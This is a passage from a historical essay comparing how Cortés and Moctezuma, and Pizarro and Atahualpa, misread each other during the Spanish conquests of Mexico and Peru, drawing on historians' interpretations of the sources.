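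Both sides understood gifts as diplomacy but drew opposite conclusions from them. According to World History Connected's review of Townsend's later book, *Fifth Sun*, Moctezuma first tried to persuade the strangers not to visit his city. When that failed, he tried gifts, tribute and marriages, which were sensible ways to settle matters with another ruler in his part of the world. But to men who had come for gold, a gift of gold was evidence that there was more inland, so his gifts gave Cortés more reason to come.

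The two sides could talk because of a young woman whom the Spaniards christened Marina and the Nahuas called Malintzin. She had grown up speaking Nahuatl and learned Maya after being sold to Maya owners, who passed her on to the Spaniards. At first she translated Nahuatl into Maya, and a Spaniard who had lived among the Maya after a shipwreck translated the Maya into Spanish. Later she learned Spanish herself. Mexicans have often called her a traitor, but a reviewer in World History Connected objects that she had no choice and that there was no united indigenous side to betray.

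Cortés learned through her that many of Moctezuma's subjects hated paying tribute, which was what Cortés most needed to know. The lord of Cempoala, a town near the coast, approached him first and offered friendship. In July 1519 Cortés sent one ship to Spain with the news and scuttled the rest so nobody could turn back. He then marched inland with fifteen horses. He knew how the empire might break apart, but he depended on a single chain of translation, while Moctezuma had messengers watching the Spaniards in every town.

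### Where the white gods came from

According to a well-known story, Moctezuma took Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl, who had disappeared in the east and promised to return in a year that corresponded to 1519. Cortés never mentioned this in his letters. In 1552, Francisco López de Gómara, who had been Cortés's chaplain in Spain and never saw the Americas, became one of the first to claim in print that the Mexicans had thought the Spaniards were gods.

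The part about Quetzalcoatl took longer to develop. Townsend draws on the work of Susan Gillespie, who studied every sixteenth-century text that mentions him. Before the conquest, Quetzalcoatl was a feathered serpent who moved between earth and sky, and the ritual calendar linked him to the year One Reed, which corresponded to 1519. Nothing from that period mentions his departure or return. Soon after the conquest, writers began to record stories about a mortal hero who went into exile, and in the 1540s some Spanish authors named him Quetzalcoatl. In the 1560s, the Florentine Codex combined these elements in an encyclopedia of Nahua life that the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with Nahua students.

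The version in the Codex has weaknesses. In it, the Mexica also take Juan de Grijalva, who explored the coast in 1518, for Quetzalcoatl, which undermines the coincidence of the dates. The old men whom the students interviewed in the 1550s had probably been young warriors during the war. They knew the fighting well but could not have known what Moctezuma said to his closest advisers, and most of the Spaniards' enemies at court had died. James Lockhart, who translated the text, noticed that the account reads like a fable up to the first great massacre in the city and like a military record after that.

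Townsend also suggests that the students would have found such a story comforting. They were sons and grandsons of the priests and nobles whom others blamed for failing to see the invasion coming, and the story would have let them believe that their elders had read the omens correctly, even if the omens had paralysed them.

Nahuas did, however, call the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". Townsend thinks the word also covered powerful, unpredictable beings and the people who impersonated gods at ceremonies. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier who wrote his memoirs in old age, recalled that Cortés once, as a joke, sent an ugly, lame and half-blind musketeer to accompany some local allies as a *teotl* who would kill Mexica for them. The joke makes sense if the word could mean something like "sorcerer". Nahuas also needed something to call the Spaniards, because they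 normally named people after their city or rank, and the Spaniards came from no city they knew.

Davíd Carrasco, whom Townsend lists among those who accepted the legend, complains in a review of *Fifth Sun* that she gives Moctezuma's zoo more space than the Great Temple. She may make the Mexica too secular, since a ruler can have religious and practical reasons at once. But that would not be evidence for the Quetzalcoatl story, which nobody in Mexico is known to have recorded at the time. Cook's companions, by contrast, wrote down the name Lono while they were in Hawaii.

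There is therefore a strong case that the Mexica did not take Cortés for a returning Quetzalcoatl. It is harder to say what people on the coast thought in the first weeks. Motolinía, a friar who arrived in 1524, reported that some had taken a horse and its rider for a single creature but saw their mistake within days. This fits Jervis's suggestion that people can quickly correct a belief that is wildly wrong.

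### Tlaxcala fights first

On his way to Tenochtitlan, Cortés entered Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Mexica had nearly surrounded. Moctezuma later told a Spanish captain that he had spared it to give his warriors somewhere to train. The Tlaxcalans said they had survived by defending their land. Martin (2022), in *A Reevaluation of the Role of War Captives in the Aztec Empire*, favours a political explanation of the wars between the Mexica and Tlaxcala, since Tlaxcala had good farmland, competed for trade with the Gulf coast and encouraged revolts among the empire's subjects.

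The Tlaxcalans attacked the Spaniards, whom they could easily have taken for friends of Moctezuma after all his gifts. They found that their arrows did little against metal armour, and that a few horsemen could break up a large force on open ground. Cortés also raided their homes. He wrote that he had burned more than ten villages, one with over 3,000 houses, when no warriors were there to defend them. He guarded his camp day and night for fear the Tlaxcalans would do the same to him. According to Diego Durán, a friar who grew up speaking Nahuatl, one Tlaxcalan urged the nobles to think of the children and old people who would die if they kept fighting.

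Tlaxcala could only guess what the Spaniards could do until the two sides fought. The battles gave both sides the same evidence, and they then made an alliance. Cortés told the king that he had gained new vassals, while the Tlaxcalans had found an ally that might help them defeat the Mexica.

They may have used it almost at once, at Cholula. The city had recently abandoned its alliance with Tlaxcala and joined the Mexica. Cortés went there in October 1519, although it was out of his way. His men and the Tlaxcalans killed many people who had gathered at his request. He put the dead at more than 3,000, and other early writers gave higher numbers. He claimed he had forestalled a plot.

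In his 2018 book *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, the historian Matthew Restall argues that the Tlaxcalans chose the route and planned the massacre to punish Cholula. In a review of the same name, Cañizares-Esguerra accepts this but criticises Restall for still blaming only the Spaniards for the cruelty of the war. The theory explains the detour and the choice of victims. The idea that Cortés was merely a puppet is less convincing, because a massacre on the road to Tenochtitlan also suited a commander who wanted to frighten its ruler. At the least, he was relying on the Tlaxcalans, who had an old grudge against Cholula, to tell him which people were a threat.

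If there was no plot, one of Townsend's arguments about Quetzalcoatl also becomes weaker. She says that Cholula, the god's main city, was the one place in the empire that organised an attack on Cortés as he marched inland, but the evidence for this comes largely from his excuse for killing the city's people.

### The meeting in Tenochtitlan

Moctezuma met Cortés on a causeway leading into the city on 8 November 1519 and housed him in a palace. Restall estimates that about 250 Spaniards entered, many of them wounded, though other accounts allow for many more. Hundreds or perhaps thousands of Tlaxcalans came with them. The city had about 200,000 to 250,000 inhabitants.

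Historians have explained in several ways why Moctezuma let the Spaniards in. Townsend thinks he understood the danger. By then he knew that the Spaniards won battles on open ground, and he could have beaten them only by accepting enormous losses within sight of cities that obeyed him because they thought him unbeatable. López de Gómara gave much the same reason in 1552, adding that the Tlaxcalans and others would have risen against him. Other historians have proposed that he was being cautious or waiting for the dry season.

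Restall suggests that Moctezuma was drawing the Spaniards in. His envoys had steered them through enemy country, where they would lose men, and he then housed them near his zoo and gardens. Moctezuma collected animals, plants and unusual people, and Restall thinks the pale foreigners became part of the collection and added to his prestige. This would explain why the Spaniards spent months in the palace without ruling anything. But it fits poorly with the tribute that Moctezuma offered them to stay away, and with the attempts to kill them on the road that Townsend attributes to him. Fear that a battle would damage him politically explains more of what he did.

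According to Cortés, Moctezuma greeted him with a speech recognising the king of Spain as his rightful lord and handing over the empire. Cortés sent this account to the king in 1520, after the Mexica had driven him out. The account was convenient, because under Spanish legal doctrine Charles V could annex a territory only if its people submitted voluntarily or he defeated them in a just war. If Moctezuma had submitted, the Mexica who later fought were rebels, and the war against them was just. Nearly all the other Spanish accounts repeat the claim, as Kevin Terraciano notes in his foreword to *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma* (Huber and Schwaller, 2025). In the same book, Miguel Pastrana Flores asks how the Mexica, with their own rules of government, would have understood a king giving away his throne.

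Cortés probably did not invent the whole speech. Townsend points out that it follows the polite style of the Nahua court and mentions things the Spaniards could hardly have known so early, such as the migration of the Mexica into the region. In a later passage, Moctezuma lifts his robe to show that he is flesh and blood and says that his houses are made of stone and clay. Townsend takes this as a courteous way of telling his guests that he did not think they were gods either.

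A misunderstanding is therefore possible. *The Conquest of Mexico*, a London Review of Books review of a history by Hugh Thomas, compares the speech to the Mexican habit of telling a guest that "this is your house". Thomas believed that Cortés recognized the courtesy and deliberately treated it as a legal commitment when that became useful. Cortés was used to such fictions. With a notary always present, Spanish captains in the Americas read out a document called the Requerimiento, which declared the listeners subjects of the Crown whether or not they understood it, and which made any resistance rebellion. Cortés may have been unsure what Moctezuma meant in November 1519, but by the time he wrote his letter he had a strong reason not to question whether the speech was a real commitment.

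### Moctezuma's captivity

Cortés wrote that he arrested Moctezuma a week after the meeting and ruled the empire through him for over five months. His pretext was an attack on the coast. Daniel Rey recounts in *The Spectator* that local people there had sacrificed a Spanish officer and sent his head to Moctezuma, who apologised and denied responsibility.

Townsend follows the historian Francis Brooks in doubting this. In all those months Cortés sent nobody the news that he ruled an empire, although his men could build ships. One of his captains remembered that the Spaniards could not go a musket shot from their quarters without permission. Durán's Nahua source said the captivity lasted eighty days. Moctezuma died at the end of June 1520, so it would have begun in early April.

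By April Cortés also had a motive for taking Moctezuma prisoner. Pánfilo de Narváez had landed with a larger Spanish force and orders to arrest Cortés, who, most accounts agree, learned of the landing from Moctezuma. Cortés needed to show the newcomers that he was in control and to stop the Mexica from taking advantage of the quarrel. Restall denies that Moctezuma was ever anyone's prisoner. Durán saw a painting of Moctezuma in irons that was supposed to show the day he welcomed the Spaniards, but Townsend replies that such pictures recorded important events without fixing their dates. On balance, the evidence best fits a capture in April.

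If so, the two sides spent the winter watching each other. Cortés was waiting for an answer from Spain, and Moctezuma may have been hoping that his guests would go home. Neither had a pressing reason to start a fight until Narváez arrived.

### The festival of Toxcatl and the Spanish flight

In May Cortés left a small garrison in Tenochtitlan under Pedro de Alvarado and went to the coast, where he won over most of Narváez's men. Rey notes that he took his best interpreters with him. The Mexica were preparing for Toxcatl, their dry-season festival. A young man who had spent a year living as the god Tezcatlipoca was to be sacrificed, and Martin puts the number of people sacrificed at the festival at twelve at most. During the celebrations Alvarado's soldiers blocked the exits of the temple courtyard and killed the dancers, many of them noblemen. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred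 to several thousand.

Alvarado said he believed the Mexica were about to attack. They knew the Spaniards were divided, and some of them may well have been planning something. But he could not tell preparations for a festival from preparations for an uprising, and he had no good interpreter. Even a good one might not have helped, since Mexica planning an attack would also have said it was only a festival. The Mexica had seen Spaniards in armour walk around the women grinding amaranth for the ceremony and stare into their faces, and after the killing they had no doubt that the Spaniards were hostile.

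According to RealClearHistory's *Cortes Didn't Want to Terrorize Tenochtitlan* (2018), Cortés returned on 24 June and was furious to find his men besieged and starving. He put Moctezuma on a roof to ask the warriors to stop fighting, but they refused. Moctezuma died a few days later. Spaniards said his own people had hit him with stones, but according to Restall and several Nahua accounts, the Spaniards killed him. The Mexica had already turned to his brother Cuitlahuac.

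The Spaniards tried to slip out of the city on the night of 30 June. Some remembered that a woman saw them first and raised the alarm, as Ordorica notes in *Review of Fifth Sun*. The Spaniards' horses were of little use on the narrow causeways. Cortés admitted to losing 150 Spaniards, while Díaz put the losses over that night and the following days at more than 860. Townsend estimates losses of 400 to 600 Spaniards and at least a thousand Tlaxcalans, and RealClearHistory says more than half the Spaniards were lost.

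### Why the allies stayed

The survivors struggled back to Tlaxcala, which could have destroyed them. The Mexica are said to have sent envoys offering peace and an alliance. Some Tlaxcalan leaders were in favour, but the council sided with the Spaniards. Tlaxcalans later claimed that Cortés had promised them a share of the spoils and freedom from tribute.

Historians disagree about why Tlaxcala and other cities stayed allied with Cortés. In Townsend's view, Spanish technology kept the alliance together. Towns that submitted were safe, but mounted men with lances burned those that did not, often while the towns' warriors were away. The Mexica could offer only a year's relief from tribute. Ships mattered even more than horses, because they could keep bringing more of everything. Seven arrived in mid-1520 and three more early in 1521.

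Since the 1990s, other historians have given the allies most of the credit. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck 2024) reviews eight recent books and describes how scholars reading Nahuatl and other indigenous records have stopped asking how a few Spaniards beat a huge empire. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians it discusses, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war, in which the Totonacs of the coast and the Tlaxcalans used the Spaniards for their own ends. Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often made the alliances themselves. He suggests calling the conflict the Spanish-Aztec War, but Huber objects in the introduction to *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma* that this name leaves out the Tlaxcalans. The Spanish side also included Africans, many of them enslaved, and captive Taíno people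 from the Caribbean.

Troop numbers support the recent historians' view. When Cortés reviewed his army on 28 April 1521, he counted a little over 900 men: 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and musketeers, and some 700 other foot soldiers. Nobody counted the allies reliably, and estimates run from tens of thousands to about 200,000. Even if there were only 50,000, fewer than one man in fifty was a Spaniard. The Spaniards also did not choose all the targets. Restall sees the final siege as a war among Nahua nobles, in which leading families of Texcoco, until then a partner of Tenochtitlan, joined Tlaxcala.

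But the allies' behaviour during the siege also fits Townsend's account. After the Mexica captured and sacrificed more than forty Spaniards in one day, many allies went home. The usual explanation is that Mexica priests had promised victory within eight days, and that the allies returned when it did not come. Cortés placed their return right after another ship arrived with powder and crossbows. Either way, the allies seem to have judged who was winning from what they could see. The two views are compatible, because the Spaniards could not have taken the city without the allies, and many allies stayed only while the Spaniards looked likely to win.

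### Smallpox

Smallpox came to the mainland with Narváez's expedition and reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520. It killed a very large number of people, including Cuitlahuac, who had ruled for about eighty days. Modern guesses at the death toll are often between a quarter and a half of the city, but there is little direct evidence for them. World History Connected's reviewer writes that the disease had devastated the Mexica by the time they fought, and EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* says it left them unable to defend themselves.

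Townsend cites the military historian Ross Hassig, who pointed out that smallpox also struck the Spaniards' allies, so it did not obviously tip the balance between the two armies. After the epidemic, the Mexica held out for about three months in 1521. The disease probably did its worst political damage by killing rulers, which let Cortés influence who succeeded them in allied cities. According to EBSCO, many indigenous people saw it as a sign that the gods favoured the Spaniards. Neither side knew that the disease was coming or what caused it, so understanding each other better would not have helped.

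### The siege and the conventions of war

Cortés began the siege in late May 1521 with thirteen small warships on the lake and a blockade of the city's food and water. The city fell in August, when the Spaniards captured Cuauhtemoc, the last Mexica ruler. Writers of the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries put the Mexica dead at about 100,000 to 240,000, and the higher figure would be roughly the whole population. Chroniclers of Mexico are known for unreliable numbers. Durán wrote that the Mexica sacrificed 80,400 people at a single temple dedication in 1487, but Martin notes that excavators had found the remains of 142 victims under Mexico City by 2011 and later found 445 skulls from the city's main skull rack.

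Clendinnen argued in an influential 1991 essay, "Fierce and Unnatural Cruelty", that the two sides followed different rules. A Mexica warrior earned his reputation by fighting an equal face to face, ideally taking him alive. Killing from a distance with a gun or crossbow brought no honour, and starving out a city full of women and children was shameful. The Spaniards considered these ordinary methods of war but saw the sacrifice of prisoners as an atrocity.

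The two sides also disagreed about how a war ends. When the town of Cuetlaxtla revolted in the fifteenth century, the Mexica defeated its army, executed its lords and raised its tribute, but spared the inhabitants. A city that surrendered under those conventions kept its gods and a local government. The Spaniards wanted the Mexica to become permanent subjects of a foreign king and change their religion. Cortés kept offering terms to Tenochtitlan as it starved and could not understand why it refused. He had hoped to present the city to Charles V intact, but he ended up destroying it house by house.

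Martin thinks historians have greatly exaggerated the importance of taking captives in Mexica warfare. He calculates from Durán's figures that the city sacrificed about 250 to 300 people a year, and many of those were slaves, women or children who had not been captured in battle. The Mexica's obsidian-edged wooden swords and spear throwers could easily kill, and their warriors charged in close ranks, which made it hard to seize anyone. If warriors took prisoners only when they had the chance, the practice cannot explain why the Mexica lost the war.

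Clendinnen's findings about the siege, as Townsend reports them, are close to this. The warriors despised the Spaniards and usually killed them with a blow to the back of the head, as they killed criminals. They once had hold of Cortés and may have spared him in the hope of taking him alive, but that seems to have been an exception. They sacrificed captured Spaniards within sight of the others to terrify them. *The Hunger of the Gods*, a London Review of Books review of Clendinnen's book on the Aztecs, describes warriors wearing the flayed skins of men they had caught, with the beards still on the faces. The Spaniards could understand these displays without knowing any Mexica conventions.

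Her argument about surrender holds up better than the one about captives. After Cuauhtemoc gave himself up, the Spaniards demanded all the gold they had lost when they fled the city. Nahua witnesses remembered a leading priest angrily refusing until Cuauhtemoc calmed him. Within a few years the Spaniards had tortured Mexica leaders for treasure and hanged Cuauhtemoc.

### Were the Spaniards better at reading signs?

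In *The Conquest of America* (1982), the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov argued that the Spaniards won because they were better at interpreting and using signs. In his account, they focused on what to do and used words to influence other people, while the Mexica were more concerned with how to know and looked for answers in omens and the order of the world. He thought this left the Mexica unable to improvise and with a "paralyzing belief that the Spaniards are gods."

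Townsend objects that Todorov based his picture of a paralysed Moctezuma mainly on texts that Nahuas wrote a generation or more after the conquest. Participants described Moctezuma receiving such a constant stream of reports that he asked the Spaniards to spare him their sermon because he had already heard it. The Mexica also improvised very well during the war, as the next pages of their own accounts show. Todorov himself noted that the Indians learned Spanish much faster than the Spaniards learned their languages, which is odd if the Spaniards were so much better at communicating.

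The Spaniards had one advantage in information that did not depend on any special talent for signs. By 1519 they had been conquering islands in the Caribbean for 25 years. They had the printing press to spread what travellers learned, and in July 1520, while Cortés was recovering in Tlaxcala, the German artist Albrecht Dürer was admiring Mexican goldwork on display in Brussels. Cortés knew that Moctezuma existed and where to find him, while Moctezuma had no way of finding out who Charles V was.

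The Spaniards were also not particularly good at judging the people in front of them. *Old World Princes And New World Potentates*, an essay on how early conquerors described indigenous rulers, points out that it is hard to be certain who matters in an unfamiliar culture. Cortés assumed that he could control the kingdom by holding its king, much as Cook did when he tried to take Kalaniʻōpuʻu hostage. Within weeks of Moctezuma's arrest, his subjects had stopped obeying him and chosen another ruler.

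### What they misread and what they could not counter

Moctezuma's worst mistake was about what the Spaniards wanted. He knew how to deal with strangers who wanted tribute, an alliance or a visit to his city. According to Durán, he had priests and sages search their books and traditions, but the only useful answer came from one man, who said correctly that the first ships had come to scout a route and that others would follow. Moctezuma could not have learned from this that a distant king would claim the whole country for good. The right explanation was probably not among those he considered, as with the islanders and the survey ship.

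The Tlaxcalans judged the Spaniards' fighting ability much better than their long-term aims. They defeated their old enemy, the Mexica, and some of them later fought alongside the Spaniards in Guatemala and northern Mexico. As late as 1584 a Tlaxcalan delegation went to Spain and obtained a coat of arms and privileges from Philip II, but they had to ask as his subjects. By the time the Spaniards ruled Tlaxcala, the Mexica were no longer a rival power that the Tlaxcalans could use against Spain.

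The Mexica read Spanish military strength accurately and early. Their messengers' first report described the iron weapons, horses and dogs, and Moctezuma said in his speech from the roof, "we are not their match". Their warriors kept fighting. They mounted captured swords on poles to use against horses, drove stakes into the lakebed to stop the warships, and steered their canoes in zigzags so that gunners could not aim. They remembered a Spanish catapult crew shouting and jabbing fingers at one another after its stone dropped almost straight down. But they had no gunpowder for the cannon they captured, so they sank it in the lake. They could not breed horses, stop ships from reaching the coast or protect every subject town from a raid.

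Townsend concludes that the Spaniards were bound to win, under Cortés or someone who came soon after him. That is plausible, given how often Europeans beat larger armies in the Americas, but it does not follow that the war had to come in 1520 or destroy the city. If Moctezuma had known in April 1519 what he knew a year later, he could have attacked 500 men on a beach while they had few allies. That would probably have given his successors some time, and perhaps the chance to learn to use horses and steel, but more ships would have come, and sooner or later they would have brought smallpox.

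Even with better information, Moctezuma would have struggled to make a lasting bargain. Cortés might have accepted a rich yearly tribute, but he had no authority to make promises for the governor of Cuba, the king or any later captain seeking conquests. The uneasy peace in Tenochtitlan broke down when one such captain, Narváez, arrived to arrest Cortés.

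## Pizarro and Atahualpa: Peru, 1532 to 1536

When Francisco Pizarro marched into the Andes in September 1532, he knew how Cortés had taken Mexico. Atahualpa, the ruler he was looking for, had almost certainly never heard of Mexico. The Inca empire ran from what is now Ecuador to Chile and had several million people, but it had no known dealings with the Mexica.

Most of what we know about Pizarro and Atahualpa's meeting at Cajamarca, a town in the northern highlands of Peru, comes from the men who attacked Atahualpa there. Pizarro's brother Hernando described it a year later in his *Letter to the Royal Audience of Santo Domingo*. Francisco de Jerez, the expedition's secretary, published a longer account in 1534. Both men had to justify an attack on a ruler who had come at their invitation. Historians often compare their accounts with an Inca version that Titu Cusi Yupanqui, Atahualpa's nephew,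 dictated to a priest in 1570.

### What Atahualpa knew

Atahualpa's father, the emperor Huayna Capac, died in the 1520s, probably in an epidemic. Many historians think this was smallpox that had spread ahead of the Spaniards, although nobody recorded the symptoms clearly enough to be sure. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* lists disease among the causes of the Inca defeat, alongside technology, local alliances and civil war. If the diagnosis is right, smallpox also helped cause the civil war, because Huayna Capac's death left two of his sons fighting over the empire.

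Huascar ruled in Cuzco, the capital. His brother Atahualpa held Quito in the north, and told the Spaniards that Huascar had attacked him after seven years of peace. Covey's *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* instead describes Atahualpa as a military governor with no legitimate claim to the throne. Atahualpa's generals took Cuzco and captured Huascar just as the Spaniards were crossing the mountains, so Atahualpa was about to rule the whole empire when they arrived.

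Atahualpa had several reports about the Spaniards. A chief from the coast sent him an iron collar, with word that they mistreated local lords and put them in chains. This was true, and Pizarro had also burned a chief and many leading men in the area for allegedly plotting against him. But the chief added that the Spaniards were no good at fighting, and claimed to have killed three of them and a horse. One of Atahualpa's captains, who visited the Spaniards on the march, reported that they were not warriors, that they unsaddled their horses at night, and that he could defeat them all with two hundred men.

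A third source of information was a coastal chief whom Pizarro sent to Atahualpa's camp. An uncle of Atahualpa asked the chief what weapons the Christians had, and he described their horses, lances, swords, crossbows and guns. His listeners replied that there were few Christians and that horses carried no weapons, and said they were not afraid of two guns.

The Incas were right about the numbers, but they had never experienced a cavalry charge, and large bodies of foot soldiers had decided their own wars. This looks more like a case of differing priors than of private information, since the messenger told them plainly what mounted men could do and they had no good reason to believe him.

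Religious advice encouraged them too. Atahualpa later complained that the keeper of the great coastal shrine at Pachacamac had foretold that all the Christians would die. A servant of the shrine said that its god had told people not to fear the horses.

The Spanish force of about 168 men therefore looked safe to let in. It had about sixty horses, while Atahualpa had perhaps thirty thousand soldiers or more in his camp. Hernando Pizarro admitted that the Incas "could very easily have stopped us" in the mountain passes, where horses could not leave the road, but nobody defended the passes. Atahualpa sent food and asked what day the Spaniards would arrive.

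Atahualpa may also have wanted something from the Spaniards. Pizarro had repeatedly offered to help him in his wars. Another Spaniard, Miguel de Estete, wrote that Atahualpa later confessed to planning to breed the horses, sacrifice some of the men and castrate others to guard his women. The Spaniards had an obvious motive for recording such a confession, but the plan would explain why he wanted them to reach Cajamarca alive.

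### What Pizarro knew

Pizarro had spent thirty years in the Americas. Cortés's letters had been in print since 1522, and Cortés was in Spain when Pizarro went there to seek permission for his expedition. The conquest of Mexico had shown that an empire could have bitter enemies within its borders, and that a small force might gain a great deal by seizing the empire's ruler, as Cortés had seized Moctezuma.

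Taking noble hostages was an old practice, however. Covey points out that Spaniards knew it from ballads about medieval heroes such as El Cid. Spanish forces had captured King Francis I of France in 1525, and Pope Clement VII had surrendered to Habsburg soldiers in 1527. Both men made large concessions to regain their freedom. Like Cook, Pizarro had first tried the method on lesser rulers. On the way to Cajamarca, he had taken the lord of an island prisoner and released him in return for a promise of loyalty.

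Pizarro collected information more ruthlessly than Atahualpa did. He had interpreters from the Peruvian coast, and his men questioned captives separately and tortured some. He learned from local chiefs that there was a civil war and that many people hated Atahualpa. One chief said that Atahualpa had killed four thousand of the chief's five thousand people because the chief had hidden from him.

The Spaniards still did not understand much of what they saw. Jerez thought "Cuzco" was the name of the emperor as well as his city, and he called Inca temples mosques. But for his plan, Pizarro needed to know only who ruled the empire, where that ruler was and who would be glad to see him fall.

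Pizarro even told Atahualpa something close to the truth about what Spain wanted. When an envoy described Atahualpa's victories, Pizarro replied that his own lord ruled the whole world and had servants greater than Atahualpa. He said he was only travelling to "the other sea" and would let Atahualpa keep his position if he was friendly. Pizarro thought the envoy's account was meant to frighten him, although it was largely accurate. Atahualpa had good reason to dismiss a claim to the whole world from a man with so few soldiers.

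### 15 November: the visit and the drink

The Spaniards reached Cajamarca on the afternoon of Friday 15 November. The town was nearly empty, and the Inca army was camped about a league away. Pizarro sent Hernando de Soto with fifteen or twenty horsemen to invite Atahualpa to a meeting. He then sent his brother after them with twenty more, in case the first party got into trouble.

They found Atahualpa sitting on a low stool, looking at the ground, with a crimson fringe across his forehead. Soto spoke to him through an interpreter, but a chief answered for Atahualpa. According to one Spanish account, Soto rode so close that his horse's breath moved the fringe, and Atahualpa did not flinch. Some of his men ran from a horse, and he had them killed for it.

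Atahualpa began to speak only when Hernando arrived. He mentioned the chief's report that the Spaniards were cruel and fought poorly. Hernando answered that one horse would be enough for all that chief's people, and that ten horsemen could deal with any rebels Atahualpa wanted to subdue. Hernando recalled that Atahualpa smiled "like a man who did not think so much of us." Hernando did not have to prove his boast during the visit.

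Women then brought maize beer in gold cups. The Spaniards tried to decline, saying they were fasting, but Jerez says they gave in when Atahualpa insisted. Covey explains that an Inca ruler who offered strangers beer was marking them as his subjects. If so, Atahualpa could believe they had accepted his authority by drinking, while the Spaniards thought they had only been polite in accepting his hospitality. Atahualpa promised to visit Pizarro the next day.

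In Titu Cusi's version, a Spaniard took the golden cup and poured the beer on the ground, which made Atahualpa very angry. Hernando's letter does not mention a drink. Jerez's account at least makes some offence plausible, since the guests were plainly reluctant to drink. The disagreement matters because Titu Cusi's story gives Atahualpa a reason for what he did the next day.

The Spaniards spent a frightened night. One of them remembered men wetting themselves in terror.

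### 16 November: the procession and the ambush

On Saturday morning Atahualpa sent word that he would come with armed men, because the Spaniards had brought weapons to his camp. Pizarro replied that Atahualpa could come however he liked and would find a friend and brother. Pizarro hid his horsemen in the long buildings around the square, placed his small cannon in a stone fort beside it, and told the men to wait for a signal.

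Atahualpa left his camp around noon and stopped just outside the town. According to Hernando, Atahualpa wanted to sleep there and come in the morning, but Pizarro begged him to hurry because supper was waiting. Atahualpa asked for a Spaniard to be sent to him first. Jerez says that Pizarro had refused an earlier such request, saying it was not the custom, but both accounts agree that a Spaniard eventually went out. Atahualpa then moved on, leaving most of his soldiers behind.

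Atahualpa entered the square near sunset with five or six thousand people. Men in chequered clothing swept the road ahead of him, and others sang and danced. Chiefs carried him on a litter lined with parrot feathers and plates of gold and silver. Hernando Pizarro says Atahualpa's attendants were unarmed except for small darts and slings under their shirts. Jerez took the hidden slings as evidence of treachery, but men who intended to fight sixty horsemen would probably have brought their long spears.

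The square looked empty. Some of Atahualpa's men climbed to the fort and raised a lance. Jerez believed this was a signal to attack, while Hernando said they were planting a banner to take possession of the place. Hernando's explanation is more likely, because the men in the square had few weapons to attack with.

Vicente de Valverde, a Dominican friar, came out with an interpreter, a cross and a religious book. He said he had come to teach the things of God. Atahualpa asked for the book, and it ended up on the ground. Atahualpa then said he would stay where he was until the Spaniards returned everything they had stolen in his lands. He stood up in his litter and spoke to his people, and Valverde went back to report to Pizarro.

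The cannon fired and the horsemen charged out. People trying to escape broke down part of the wall around the square. Pizarro caught Atahualpa by the arm but could not pull him down, because the litter was too high. The Spaniards killed the chiefs carrying it until it fell. Jerez put the dead at two thousand and said no Inca raised a weapon against a Spaniard. The attack lasted about half an hour. The soldiers outside the town made no resistance, which Hernando attributed to nightfall.

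### Five accounts of the book

Seed's *Failing to Marvel* (1991) compares Jerez's story of the book with those of three writers of Andean descent. One is Titu Cusi. The others are Guaman Poma, who came from a family of lords that the Incas had conquered, and Garcilaso de la Vega, the son of a Spaniard and an Inca noblewoman. Neither Guaman Poma nor Garcilaso was alive in 1532. Hernando Pizarro's letter gives a fifth account of how the book reached the ground.

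| Account | What happened to the book | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hernando Pizarro, 1533 | Atahualpa asked for it and threw it down | Pride |
| Jerez, 1534 | He struck the friar's arm, opened it himself and threw it several paces | Arrogance |
| Titu Cusi, 1570 | He threw down a letter or book that two Spaniards showed him | A Spaniard had poured away his drink |
| Guaman Poma, 1615 | He leafed through it and flung it away | It did not speak to him, though the friar said it had told him things |
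| Garcilaso, 1617 | The friar dropped it when he stood up in alarm | Accident |

Seed is more interested in why Jerez was so annoyed than in which account is true. He complained that Atahualpa had not marvelled at the letters and paper "like other Indians". European travellers reported the same wonder at writing among the Tupi of Brazil in 1556, in Delhi in 1817 and in the South Pacific in 1836. Seed doubts that such different peoples all reacted alike. She suggests that educated Europeans expected awe because they were used to it from people at home who could not read.

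This is a persuasive account of what the Spaniards expected to see. The book was supposed to show the superiority of their religion and civilisation, but it could do so only to someone who already knew what it was. Atahualpa was capable of taking an interest in writing. A Spaniard who later came to Peru heard that Atahualpa, while captive, had asked one man to write down a word and others to read it, and so learned how writing worked.

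Seed also warns that agreement among Spanish witnesses may show only that they shared the same prejudices. That is a fair reason not to accept Atahualpa's arrogance as fact, but the other accounts have their own biases. Titu Cusi wanted the Spanish Crown to recognise him as the rightful lord of Peru, and Garcilaso wrote for Spanish readers and blamed the interpreter. Some details are more believable because they do not help the person reporting them. Jerez and Hernando were defending the attack, yet both wrote that Atahualpa demanded the return of stolen goods. He probably did, so he came to the square with a complaint about how the Spaniards had behaved.

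### A declaration for people at home

Seed presumes that Valverde read Atahualpa the Requerimiento, the declaration that captains used in Mexico and elsewhere. The jurist Juan López de Palacios Rubios wrote it in 1513 at the request of King Ferdinand. It stated that God had placed the pope over all peoples, and that a pope had granted these lands to the Spanish monarchs. It required listeners to accept the authority of the Church and the Crown. If they refused, the Spaniards would make war on them, enslave them and take their property, and any deaths would be the listeners' own fault.

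The Requerimiento was nearly useless as a signal to the people it addressed, since they seldom understood it. The historian Lewis Hanke, whom Seed quotes, found that captains read it to trees and empty huts, muttered it at the edge of sleeping villages, or recited it from ships approaching an island. This makes sense only if the intended audience was in Spain, where the notary's record of the reading made the war lawful.

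The Requerimiento told its hearers what Atahualpa most needed to know, that these men claimed his country permanently for a king overseas, but it is uncertain whether he heard any of it. In Jerez's account, Valverde's speech is short, asks Atahualpa to be a friend of the Christians and contains no threats. By Covey's account, Pizarro's contract obliged him to approach native rulers peacefully and explain Spain's Catholic mission to them. Sending Valverde out with a book let Pizarro claim that he had done so, whatever the friar said.

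The friar Bartolomé de las Casas, the best-known Spanish critic of the conquests, argued that no law binds people who cannot understand its language. Seed replies that better translation would not have solved the problem. Even with an excellent interpreter, Atahualpa would have faced a foreign king's claim to land he considered his own, and understanding it clearly might have made him fight sooner.

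### Diplomacy betrayed

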